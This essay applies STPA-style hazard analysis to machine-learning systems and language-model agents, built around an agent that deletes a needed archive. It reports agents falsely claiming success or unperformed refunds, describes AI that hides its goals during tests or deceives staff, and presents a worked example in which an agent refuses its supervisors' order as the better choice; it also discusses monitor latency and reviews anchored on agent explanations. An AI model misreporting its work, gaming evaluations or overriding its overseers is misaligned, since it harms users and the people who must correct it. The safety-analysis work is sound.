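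Reports from real use suggest that agents seldom alert users when something goes wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports of incidents or demonstrated attacks that recorded its reaction. One agent declared "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but people who never notice a loss don't report it.

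Other false assurances occur when the agent has evidence against its own claim or never carried out the action. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that announced actions the database did not record, such as a refund. Such claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This second source of feedback could plausibly explain the difference, but one telecom benchmark is not enough to establish that.

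Advani also asked language models to judge from the transcripts whether the agents had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no model scored above 0.65, apparently because confident closing messages misled the judges. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the transcripts did contain clues. But the file-cleaning agent's transcript would read the same whether or not the job needed the folders, so even the best reviewer would need other evidence.

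### When the agent can find the missing variable

f is fixed in the formal argument, but a capable agent can change it. If the file-cleaning agent can run commands on the server, it may be able to list the scheduled jobs and read the restore script. It might also infer from a folder's name that the finance department will want the folder again. The gap therefore depends on what information and tools the agent has and whether it uses them.

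Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. In three tasks, the destructive behaviour was visible in a single readable script. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, avoided the harm in only one task, by decompiling a program to see what it did and then asking the user. Copilot also avoided it in one, by reading the packaging scripts first. Analysts therefore cannot assume that an agent will look up a fact just because it can.

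The researchers then ran Claude Code on their own file system, which listed every file change after each command and let the agent undo it. This feedback led the agent to reverse the harm in 8 of the 11 tasks, without any extra instruction to look for damage. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. When a deployment script deleted the source code, for example, the agent took this to be normal, since the feedback showed that the files were gone but not that the user wanted them. The file system kept those changes provisional, so the user could still reject them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and an agent might overlook a harmful change in a longer list.

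Models also differ in how they use the same information. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, all 11 models had the same instructions, tools and access to the system's state, but the share of runs with unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%.

A process model can lose distinctions as well as gain them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) attributes state aliasing, in which a model treats different states as the same, to insufficient observation, to a model that compresses away a critical feature, or to a failure to integrate past observations. Only the first requires new information from outside. In the other two cases the information reached the agent, and a better agent might have kept it or might recover it from the original data. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which a user's instructions had dropped out of the agent's working context, usually because the software shortened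 a long session. Once that happened, even a better model would not have had the instructions.

An analysis of an agent's process model is therefore valid only for one version of the agent, with a specific set of tools, permissions and working context. Engineers need to revisit the analysis when any of these change, even if the change is an improvement. An agent that gains access to the job scheduler can find out about the restore job, but it may also be able to change the schedule, and its process model may leave out the effects of doing that.

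An agent might also detect that its model is inadequate. Some of the methods cited in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* look for missing distinctions, such as when the same apparent state needs different responses. These methods depend on evidence that the file-cleaning agent does not receive, because every deletion appears to succeed and the failure notice goes to the operator on 1 October. *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026) proposes that agents manipulate their environment to get feedback. The file-cleaning agent could rename a folder and wait for someone to complain. If a quarterly job uses the folder, the agent might have to wait three months, and renaming the folder could break the job.

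### Methods that change the agent

Researchers have long tried to train or program agents to avoid side effects. The 2020 survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues covers several approaches, and the formal argument helps explain where each can work.

Model updates correct the agent's objective or add a penalty for known side effects. In one method, the agent treats the designer's stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a complete statement of it. By its developers' own account, this method did not scale to large, complex settings. In another, the agent leaves alone any feature that people might not want changed, and asks a human for permission if it cannot finish the task otherwise. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about features in the model, but it does not help with features the model leaves out.

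Impact penalties apply to changes the agent makes to its surroundings. A penalty on every deletion would treat the archive and a useless folder alike. A penalty on irreversible changes might lead the agent to move folders instead of deleting them, which would protect the archive even though the agent had no information about the job. But the agent would have to represent reversibility correctly, including the effect of a shorter backup period. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the best-known method of this kind was hard to apply beyond simple grid worlds, and that its results depended on the baseline from which it measured change.

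With human feedback, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that trigger the side effect, because it can learn to associate those conditions with a penalty. In the file store, the trigger is the job's need for the folder, which the agent cannot observe. Complaints about the archive and praise for clearing out useless folders would apply to the same model state, so the agent could only learn to delete more or fewer old folders overall.

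The people giving feedback may also be misinformed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that evaluators judge what they believe an AI system did, which may differ from what it did. An operator who has read that the deletion was safe may reward it, and training on that reward would make the agent more likely to repeat it. The paper proposes modelling the evaluator's beliefs and interpreting the feedback accordingly. This works in theory if the model of those beliefs is complete enough, but the paper acknowledges that a precise model is unrealistic.

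*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained language-model agents on examples of actions they should not take, but none of the trained versions learned to ask for clarification in new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. Direct instructions had more effect in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, where a policy of confirming actions reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% in three models but also lowered task success by 13–17 percentage points.

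Very little feedback can be enough if it concerns the right variable. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) placed language-model agents in a grid world where the direct route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, from which the agent could not retrieve it. Trapping the box lowered a hidden score but not the visible reward. Agents that reasoned step by step without learning from warnings took the direct route, with a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of about 35. Agents that learned only from the reward adopted the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction." Agents that could learn from a one-bit danger warning found the safe detour within nine attempts and raised the hidden score to 43.

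The warning came from a program that had access to the hidden score. To give the file-cleaning agent a similar warning, someone would first have to realise that restore jobs matter, and then connect the agent to a source of information about them.

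## Applying the analysis to machine-learning components

An analyst can read the file-cleaning agent's rule and list the variables in its process model, but cannot do either with a neural network. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights that together serve as both the process model and the decision rule, and no single weight represents "person" or "restore job". The network can reliably tell two situations apart only if it learned to do so in training, so analysts have to examine the training data as well as the controller.

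*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, leaves open whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that developers specify through examples rather than explicit procedures. Researchers who have tried the analysis on such systems have changed quite different parts of it.

### Testing a controller that nobody can read

One answer is to replace reading with experiments. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The drone's network turns sensor readings directly into movements, so it has no separate navigation or obstacle-avoidance modules to draw in a control structure. The researchers instead divided the mission into phases, wrote unsafe control actions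 for the obstacle-avoidance phase, and varied the conditions to see when those actions occurred.

In still air the drone got past a single tree in all 20 runs. Its success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The flight paths at 9 metres per second showed that it sometimes steered too little and sometimes too much.

The analysis also showed a violation that the success rate did not capture. Even in still air, the drone broke a safety constraint requiring it to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, though it did not hit the tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second, which is hard to reconcile with their own constraint. All 20 runs succeeded, but that is too few to rule out a true failure rate of almost 14% at 95% confidence. The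 researchers then retrained the drone with wind and a penalty for flying too close, but they do not report how it performed.

Experiments like these cover only the conditions someone decides to vary and the outcomes someone decides to measure. If the drone's noise drove nesting birds out of the forest, for example, neither the success rate nor the distance to the nearest tree would change. Senczyszyn and colleagues accept that their method cannot guarantee that every loss scenario will be found.

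### The developers as controllers

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers from 2015 to 2023 that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Fourteen applied STPA unchanged, and 17 modified it, often by combining it with another method. The survey is now dated. Most of the papers concern cars, ships, drones and robots, and the only one involving a language model used ChatGPT to help with the analysis.

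The survey found that only two of the papers modelled how developers built the system as well as how it operated, although a learned controller's mistake may come from its data or training. It also found that every paper treated the learned component as a single box, so the analysis could not examine anything inside it.

Qi and colleagues propose a variant called DeepSTPA to fill both gaps. It adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, in which the developers are controllers and their design choices are control actions. In a worked example of a car's emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, one unsafe control action is a developer designing an incomplete reward function, for instance by neglecting a secondary goal.

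Including the developers in the control structure is useful for analyzing side effects. An analysis of only the car's operation at the puddle may suggest just that it should have slowed down. When the analysis includes the developers, omitting a term for wet pedestrians counts as an unsafe action on their part, and they can add it, though the analysts still have to think of the pedestrians.

DeepSTPA's other addition is less convincing. It follows the data through the layers of the network and counts a badly sized image filter as an unsafe control action, because the filter may discard information the car needs. Leveson and Thomas's definitions would make this a possible cause, which belongs in step 4. The resulting requirements are mostly standard training techniques, such as adding more varied data and replaying past experience, and meeting all of them would not establish whether the car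 brakes in time.

Qi and colleagues rate their variant as "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and ordinary STPA as "partial". They made this judgment themselves, using another team's analysis of a braking system as the baseline. A method that models more control actions will also naturally identify more unsafe ones. They rate the variant's cost and difficulty as high and STPA's as low.

### PHASE and its three cases

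*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three systems with very different learned components to test how much of the method needs adapting. The paper then presents a guideline based on this work, called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

| System | Learned component | Sources of information | Status | Unsafe control actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
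| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression | Developers of the tool and a published paper on it | Running in a Dutch hospital, but clinicians do not use its output | 33 |
| Automatic insulin dosing for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning | Regular meetings over several months with two researchers | Research | 17 for the pump in operation |
| Making images for film storyboards | Text-to-image models | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants | Public demonstration tools in general | 47 |

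The lead author carried out the analyses, and each of the three parts of the storyboard case took her 10 to 12 hours once she had the information.

Rismani and colleagues had to change Step 1 substantially. They widened the losses beyond injury and damage to include, for example, loss of privacy and of artists' creativity. They also drew the system boundaries around processes such as collecting data, building the model and using it, because developers can choose the data and the tests but cannot directly choose what the model learns.

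One hazard in the sepsis case shows why the analysis should include data collection. The tool should warn of infection before doctors suspect it, but its training data could contain entries that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the baby's illness. It would then do well on past records but poorly at the bedside, where doctors do not yet suspect sepsis. Analysts can find this flaw without interpreting the model, by asking why each entry is in the records.

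Step 2 was difficult because a component's place in the hierarchy can depend on how people use it. A sepsis alarm is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but it is effectively a controller above them if the hospital requires them to act on it. Under PHASE, analysts should model both arrangements. The insulin diagram showed a different problem, which is that the patient cannot send feedback directly to the pump or the dosing program. The program depends on a glucose sensor for its information.

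Step 3 worked almost unchanged. In step 4, Rismani and colleagues added loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the system does faster than its safeguards change. The changing catalyst at Moerdijk posed the same problem, although they call this class of scenarios unique to AI. The problem can arise much more often with learned components.

Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for PHASE:

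- It finds hazards that arise between components. An audit might find the sepsis model accurate, for example, while a doctor who misreads its alarms still harms a baby.
- It brings social causes and social harms into the analysis.
- It lets analysts trace a harm back to the people who can correct it, whether they collected the data, built the model or used it.
- It gives them a structure to update as the system changes.

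The evidence for these benefits comes from Rismani and colleagues' own reflection on the three cases and a pilot with graduate students. No second team analysed the same systems with another method. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can leave things out. Their own diagram of clinical use omits nurses and parents for simplicity, although both would probably be involved. A nurse who notices that a baby looks unwell provides feedback independent of the model, and an analysis without nurses could not rely on that feedback or protect it. None of the three cases involves an agent that uses tools to carry out open-ended tasks.

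### Amazon's warehouse robots

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), the most detailed of these analyses, examines warehouse robots that move among people, carrying shelves and goods at up to 2 metres per second. Negri, head of Amazon's centre for robotics safety, presented it at an MIT workshop in March 2026. A neural network combines data from a laser scanner and a depth camera into a picture of the surroundings, and other software plans the path and controls the motors. Negri analysed an assumed baseline design that cannot recognise unfamiliar inputs or detect a gradual loss of accuracy.

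The analysis starts from three losses: a robot injures or kills a worker, it damages the warehouse, or work stops. The three hazards are that a robot touches or comes very close to a person, that it moves at speed near people, and that it is in a restricted zone or unable to move. One of the constraints requires a robot to slow to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and to 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. Negri derives nine unsafe control actions from these losses, hazards and constraints.

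| Controller | Command | When it is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion controller | Stop | A person is within braking distance and the command is absent, or late; or it stays in force when nobody is there |
| Motion controller | Start moving again | A person is still 0.8 metres away |
| Motion controller | Slow down | A person is within 2 metres and the command is absent, or too weak |
| Path planner | Change route | The path leads into a restricted zone and the command is absent |
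| Perception software | Update the picture of the surroundings | The update comes too late to correct a position error, or is wrong but has high confidence |

The last row stretches the method by treating a picture of the surroundings, which is information, as a command. As a result, the analysts ask in step 3, rather than step 4, how the network could be wrong.

Negri then selects nine scenarios that could lead to these actions, and attributes most of them to flaws in the process model rather than broken hardware. In one, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds and a person steps into the blind spot. In another, radio interference blocks an emergency stop command, and the robot cannot detect that it missed one. Two involve errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. In a fifth, the scanner's signal slowly weakens without setting off an alarm. In a sixth, a crowded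 scene with 15 people and eight robots raises the total delay to 116 milliseconds, although every component is within its specification. The remaining three concern clothing, lighting and fleet size.

Workers wear yellow vests that do not match the training data. The network confidently misclassifies the workers, so the motion controller has no person in its process model and does not stop, even though no component has failed.

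Road tests suggest that this is realistic. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three cars at night towards a dummy on a crossing. When the dummy wore black clothing with reflective strips at the joints, which help human drivers recognise a person, two of the cars never slowed down. Both had slowed in some trials when it wore plain black. Kidd and Spivey could not establish why, but suggest that the systems may have registered separate pieces instead of a human shape. They tested the strips on black clothing, not on the fluorescent material of a safety vest. In tests with clothing that roadside assistance workers use, the effects ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

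An analyst could find the vest scenario without access to the weights by comparing what people wear on the warehouse floor with what people wear in the training images. The comparison would work equally well for raincoats or wheelchairs, if someone thought to check for them.

The lighting's colour temperature shifts from 4,000 kelvin to a bluer 5,500 kelvin, and over three months the network's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7%, which more than quadruples its error rate. The robot cannot calculate its own accuracy because it doesn't have the correct answers to compare against, and the human operator receives only periodic logs.

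The description of the robots' operating conditions also omits colour temperature. It specifies how bright the lighting must be and that it comes from fluorescent and LED lamps, so a manager could replace the lamps, check the new ones against the written limits and find nothing wrong. Colour temperature would then be missing from both the designers' document and the robot's process model, even though it mattered.

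When a system designed for 20 robots grows to 50, the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot at top speed travels about 4 centimetres during the shorter delay and 36 during the longer one before it begins to brake. Negri requires a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and never later than 150. No individual robot is faulty, so a test of one robot would not reveal the problem. The stated operating conditions allow 40 robots in a zone, which does not quite match the design figure of 20, but 50 exceeds both limits.

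Negri does not say whether Amazon measured any of these figures or chose them to illustrate the scenarios. From the analysis he derives eight safety requirements and a runtime supervisor, a separate layer of software that can slow or stop the robot. He reports that the new design satisfies all eight requirements. He also credits the baseline with meeting the limit on delay and the target of detecting 98% of hazards, although the growing fleet would push the delay over the limit and the changing light would probably push detection below the target. When he presented the work, it was a proposal by Amazon, which operates the robots, and had no field results. Simulation was under way, but Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots or a six-month trial with 120.

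### A system that only answers questions

A language model that retrieves documents and answers questions about them is simpler to analyse, because it affects the world only through the person who reads the answer. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) analysed such a system for the US Defense Department, with a fictional intelligence analyst as the user. They found that even experts struggled to list hazards from a "blank page", so they built a reusable model in which a user enters a query, the system generates an answer, the user acts on it, and harm may follow.

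They drew six general scenarios from this model, including malicious use, too much or too little reliance on the system, and poor answers that nobody detects. They rated undetected poor answers high for both technical risk and impact. Each scenario comes with suitable tests, so testers without access to the model itself can still test the system with users.

A ready-made list saves time, but it has the same weakness as the guide phrases that analysts once used as a checklist. It also depends on a person being able to intervene before the output leads to harm. If the system could delete the documents as well as quote them, it might do the damage before anyone read the answer. None of the six scenarios directly covers a harmless request from an authorised user that leads to a harmful action.

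### From a list of hazards to fewer accidents

These analyses produced specific questions that engineers can act on, such as which clothes appear in the training images and which hospital records exist only because a doctor was already worried. No one yet knows whether acting on them reduces harm, because the sepsis tool does not yet influence treatment, the insulin controller is still research, and the intelligence analyst is fictional. To find out, someone would have to put the requirements into a working system and compare its accidents with those of a similar system without them. There may be few opportunities to do this, since *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that people who build products with machine learning seldom try to anticipate hazards.

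Learned components also make fixes harder to verify. When engineers add a missing check to ordinary software, they can usually see which other parts of the program it affects. But retraining a robot's network on pictures of yellow vests changes weights that the network also uses to recognise everything else. The robot may then stop for vests but become worse at detecting crouching people, and the engineers will find out only if they test for that.

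## Applying the analysis to language-model agents and the companies that run them

The warehouse robots have only a few commands, so an analyst can go through them one at a time. A language-model agent with access to a company's computers can run almost any command an employee could. Whether it does harm also depends on the people who give it tasks, set its permissions and approve its work. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes shifting attention from aligning individual agents to the system around them, by analogy with how safety engineers deal with human error.

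Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, noted that all frontier AI companies had published safety frameworks, but that none described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards. Two later studies build on his work. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

### A human in control of a system that contains AI

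*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) considers a simple arrangement in which a person or team is the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process. The controller can change the AI's instructions, replace the model or shut it down, and receives information about how the AI behaves. AI researchers use "loss of control" for anything from a sudden escape by a powerful system to society's slowly growing dependence on AI. Under STAMP, the controller has lost control whenever the system operates outside its safety constraints, so the term also covers an agent that deletes a needed archive.

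The study examines how an AI could make each part of the control loop inadequate. It lists six ways the human's process model can be wrong.

| What the staff believe | What is true |
| --- | --- |
| Training rewarded the goal they intended | The reward measured something slightly different, and the tests did not distinguish the two |
| The AI pursues the goal they trained it on | It learned another goal that led to the same behaviour in tests |
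| Tests have shown that its goals are sound | It behaved well during the tests to hide its real goals |
| It lacks certain abilities | It has them, so the safeguards are too weak |
| It is capable enough for the task | It is not, and the staff rely on it anyway |
| It will behave in use as it did in training | Its surroundings have changed, and monitoring has not picked up the effect |

Three of these errors could contribute to the loss of the finance archive. If engineers tested the file-cleaning agent on a store with no quarterly jobs, an agent that only frees space would pass as easily as one that also spares needed folders. An operator who assumes the agent can tell which folders people need overestimates it. If the finance department set up its job after the tests, the agent's surroundings have changed since then.

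However, all six errors are about the AI. An operator could understand the agent perfectly and still not know that the restore job exists. Barrett and colleagues also exclude AI systems that act as controllers, so they do not analyse what the agent's own process model leaves out.

Their main product is a table that links traits of AI to loss scenarios. Engineers can start from a violated constraint and look for traits that might explain it, while people who design regulation can start from a trait and see what it might cause. These are some of the links they draw:

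| Trait | Possible consequence |
| --- | --- |
| The AI is valuable, and people come to depend on it | Staff know that they should take it offline but do not |
| It processes information faster than people | Staff have to predict its behaviour instead of reacting to it, and predict badly |
| It changes through updates or further learning | The staff's understanding of it goes out of date |
| It can deceive | The staff receive inaccurate feedback |
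| It can act independently | It follows only the commands that suit its own goals |

Analysts are meant to use the table to prompt ideas in step 4. The risk, as with the old guide phrases, is that a team will tick off the traits without working out a whole scenario. Some entries in the column for AI traits, such as "human error", are not traits of AI.

In a worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag possible bomb plots. The agent's supervisors order it to flag every message that contains a certain term. The agent does not comply, because it predicts that the change would swamp the human analysts with false alarms. The supervisors do not understand why and force the change through. Because the agent has the better process model in this scenario, making it obey increases the chance that the analysts will miss a real threat.

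The supervisors in the example check samples of the conversations the agent did not flag, as well as those it did. A similar check would help with the file store. Of the 200 folders that pass the 60-day test, 20 belong to the restore job. If the operator picked 20 of the 200 at random and asked the departments about them, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one belonged to the job. The operator would not need to know about the job, but someone in the finance department would have to recognise the folder.

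Barrett and colleagues leave out systems of many interacting agents, AI that modifies itself or its own training, systems with no single controller, and controllers that combine people and AI. They also set aside the managers and regulators above the human controller. They did not compare their framework with others, and they consider it an open question whether it would work for AI far more capable than people.

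### A company that uses its own coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) include more of the organisation in their analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They study an AI developer that uses its own model to write and run code on its internal systems, possibly including those that test and monitor AI. They define loss of control as a state where people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

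The researchers reconstructed a generic company from legislation and from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They assumed that it has automated monitoring, human code review, restricted permissions and a team that responds to incidents, and they used three methods to examine what could still go wrong. They decided against estimating probabilities because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate a rate. They also rejected fault trees because a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable trigger.

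| Method | What the analysts examine | What they ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | A description of how an organisation intends to run a system | Does every control action have a controller and feedback? |
| STPA | The control structure | How could the controls fail to keep the system safe? |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Everyday activities and how they depend on one another | Could ordinary variation wear down controls that work as designed? |

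### Missing controllers in published safety frameworks

Engineers use STECA early in a project, when they have little more than a description of how the system should operate. AI companies do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources and turned it into a model with 21 rows. Each row has a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel. Where the sources did not mention one of these, the researchers entered "absent" instead of guessing.

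This produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents describe technical safeguards in fair detail but are much vaguer about who is in charge of them. Four of the 21 rows have no controller and five have no feedback channel. The sources do not identify who maintains the rules on what the agent can access, who assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, who can pause or restrict the model, or who reports incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk assessments, so outsiders might expect to find out who makes them.

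The sources describe technical safeguards such as access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and isolated environments, but not who writes the policy that each one enforces. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so if the agent's access grows through a series of reasonable exceptions, it may end up able to delete the finance archive without anyone having decided to allow that.

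Carlucci and colleagues also report that the sources name someone who can expand the agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because in their own table the same senior safety officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment.

A company could have assigned a role without announcing it, so a gap in its public documents may not exist inside the company. In a second pass, the researchers compared the model's requirements with other evidence, such as operational research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as met, violated or unknown. The company should then disclose whether it meets the requirements marked unknown.

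### A correct stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues define six losses: intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They concentrate on the first and last. All six are losses to the company, because the researchers leave harm to society to a separate, higher-level analysis. This keeps the system boundary clear, but a side effect on outsiders then counts only if it also hurts the company. In the same kind of analysis, a self-driving car that gets pedestrians wet would count only if this hurt the manufacturer, for example by damaging its reputation.

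The eight hazards are:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company adopts its output without effective independent checks.
- Critical monitoring data reaches people only after automated filtering.
- The safeguards do not match the model's abilities or its degree of autonomy.
- The agent works on a problem beyond its validated range.
- The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
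- The agent influences the criteria, tools or data for its own safety evaluation.
- Technical dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

Nearly all of these describe weak oversight, and none describes a harmful state of the code or data itself, such as "the file store lacks data that a person or scheduled job still needs."

The controllers in the control structure are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The agent has only two control actions, writing code and running commands. The analysis covers commands that exceed the agent's task, but the file-cleaning agent's task was to delete old folders. To catch that case, analysts would have to break "running commands" down into specific actions and ask what else depends on the files each action affects.

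The clearest result is that the safety team can correctly order the agent to stop, but only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have seen the problem and had to wait for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. This can happen even if nothing breaks. In the published descriptions, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends, and some sessions last for hours. A stop order that depends on this review comes too late to prevent anything the agent did during the session. It may also come too late to contain the damage, because automated systems may already have picked up the output and passed it on.

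Some companies also use faster software that blocks individual actions in the most autonomous sessions, but only those it classifies as high-risk. Carlucci and colleagues add a constraint that, when oversight falls behind, slows the agent down or holds back its output until the overseers catch up. The extra time helps with an unrecognised side effect only if someone uses it to look for evidence that the agent doesn't have.

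Three of the general loss scenarios in the study resemble the file-store case. In one, the controller observes the agent's behaviour accurately but has no category for the harm it causes. In another, the feedback is accurate but measures something related to the property that matters instead of the property itself, as a folder's access date is related to whether anyone needs it. In the third, output that is safe on its own becomes dangerous when combined with what is already in the system.

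### How ordinary variation adds up

In FRAM, analysts describe each activity by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls, and timing. They link two activities when one produces something the other relies on. They then ask what would happen if several activities varied at once, each within its acceptable range.

Carlucci and colleagues model four main activities: a developer works with the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept the code, and monitors check the agent's sessions. Two background activities supply the computing infrastructure and the company's policies. Much depends on the review, a single decision based on the developer's submission, the agent's explanation, the company's rules and the monitor's risk score, although the score may arrive after the reviewer has decided.

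The researchers found four patterns. The first is correlated control drift, in which the same pressures weaken every safeguard. Permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and each reviewer has more changes to read. If three safeguards each independently miss 10% of harmful changes, together they miss one in 1,000. If each safeguard's miss rate doubles to 20%, together they miss eight in 1,000.

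In the second pattern, model swap discontinuity, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly when the company upgrades the underlying model, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.

### When the agent's view becomes the standard

In the other two patterns, people end up judging the agent's work by the agent's own view of it.

Codebase saturation is a feedback cycle. The agent writes code, a developer submits it, reviewers accept it, and the agent reads it as background for its next task. With each cycle, more of the code, tests and documentation reflects the agent's judgement. Reviewers and automated checks use this material as the baseline for what is normal, so any mistake the agent makes consistently gradually becomes part of the standard used to catch mistakes.

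Suppose a coding agent writes a clean-up program for the file store that treats every folder unopened for 60 days as unused. It also writes a test that checks that the program deletes these folders, and documentation that calls them unused. The company accepts all three. The next agent to work on the store finds the 60-day rule in the documentation and takes it for company policy. Later, an engineer changes the program to spare the quarterly archive, and the test fails, so the correct program appears to be faulty.

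More tests would not help if they all relied on the same assumption. Human programmers can make this mistake too when they test their own code. But one model may write code for many teams, so the same omission can turn up across a company. An engineer who looks elsewhere for a second opinion may find the same model's work.

Rationale-anchored review can happen with a single change. The agent submits its code with an explanation, which the reviewer reads before or alongside the code. The explanation shapes what the reviewer expects to find, so the reviewer checks whether the code does what the agent intended rather than whether the company should want it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this does not depend on time pressure and can affect even a careful reviewer. The agent may also believe its explanation, for example if it has wrongly concluded that a security check was redundant.

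If the clean-up program is submitted with the explanation "removes folders that nobody uses", a reviewer can confirm that it deletes old folders and leaves the rest alone. Someone who had seen only the code might have asked whether any of the old folders were still in use. An automated reviewer may also miss this problem. According to published descriptions, such tools look for mismatches between a change and its stated purpose, but here the two match because both rest on the mistaken assumption that old folders are unused.

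Carlucci and colleagues did not measure how strongly explanations influence reviewers. Advani's finding that confident closing messages apparently misled judges fits the pattern, but the judges were language models, not people reviewing code. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) studied incidents with coding agents and found unsafe actions that came with misleading reports. It recommends that agents back up their claims with evidence from their tools. This would help when an agent claims something it did not do, but the file-cleaning agent could produce genuine evidence for everything it did. Similarly, a reviewer who read the code before the explanation might be less influenced by it but would still have to find out about the restore job.

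### How far the findings can be trusted

Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents, which describe how companies intend to work. This is a particular problem for FRAM, which is designed for observing what people actually do. The researchers have not confirmed that any of their hazards or patterns occurs in practice, and they do not rank them, because that would require companies' internal data. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job well, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works around its monitors. The researchers report dropping two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

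They also accept that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. They present their results as one defensible application of each method.

Language models helped with all three analyses. In the STPA, a model generated about 250 loss scenarios for 22 unsafe control actions, and a second instance grouped them into general types (about 30 according to the text, 35 in the table). The researchers checked the scenarios, but that would not reveal any the model had missed. If a model tends to leave out people who use data only occasionally, it may do so both as the agent that cleans the store and as the assistant that drafts the hazard analysis. The analysis would then lose its independence much as the saturated codebase did. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that using language models can skew which scenarios get attention,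 and they call the results candidates.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses part of this problem by applying STPA to a language-model tool that drafts hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model and a report released with unresolved validation errors. Fixing these would make it easier to trace how the tool reached its results, but a fully logged analysis can still omit the restore job. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that the more detailed such an analysis is, the more likely people are to assume that a system that passes it is safe.

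Companies could test the four patterns with data they may already have. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time between an alert and an intervention, the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, and the number and age of permission exceptions. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

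### Several agents in one control structure

Barrett and colleagues leave out interacting agents, and the STPA by Carlucci and colleagues has only one agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, look at organisations that run several agents and control them all. They do not use STPA, but they start from a similar idea, that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection. They describe six ways such a system can fail:

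- One agent's error spreads to others.
- Agents misunderstand each other, lose information or get stuck in a loop.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of judging independently.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or intends.
- Each agent pursues a sensible goal of its own, and the combined result is poor.

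The company could add a second agent to approve the file-cleaning agent's deletions, but if both are built on the same model, they may share its blind spots. Using a different model would not solve the problem if the second agent also sees only folder sizes and access dates, because no rule can distinguish situations in which those are identical.

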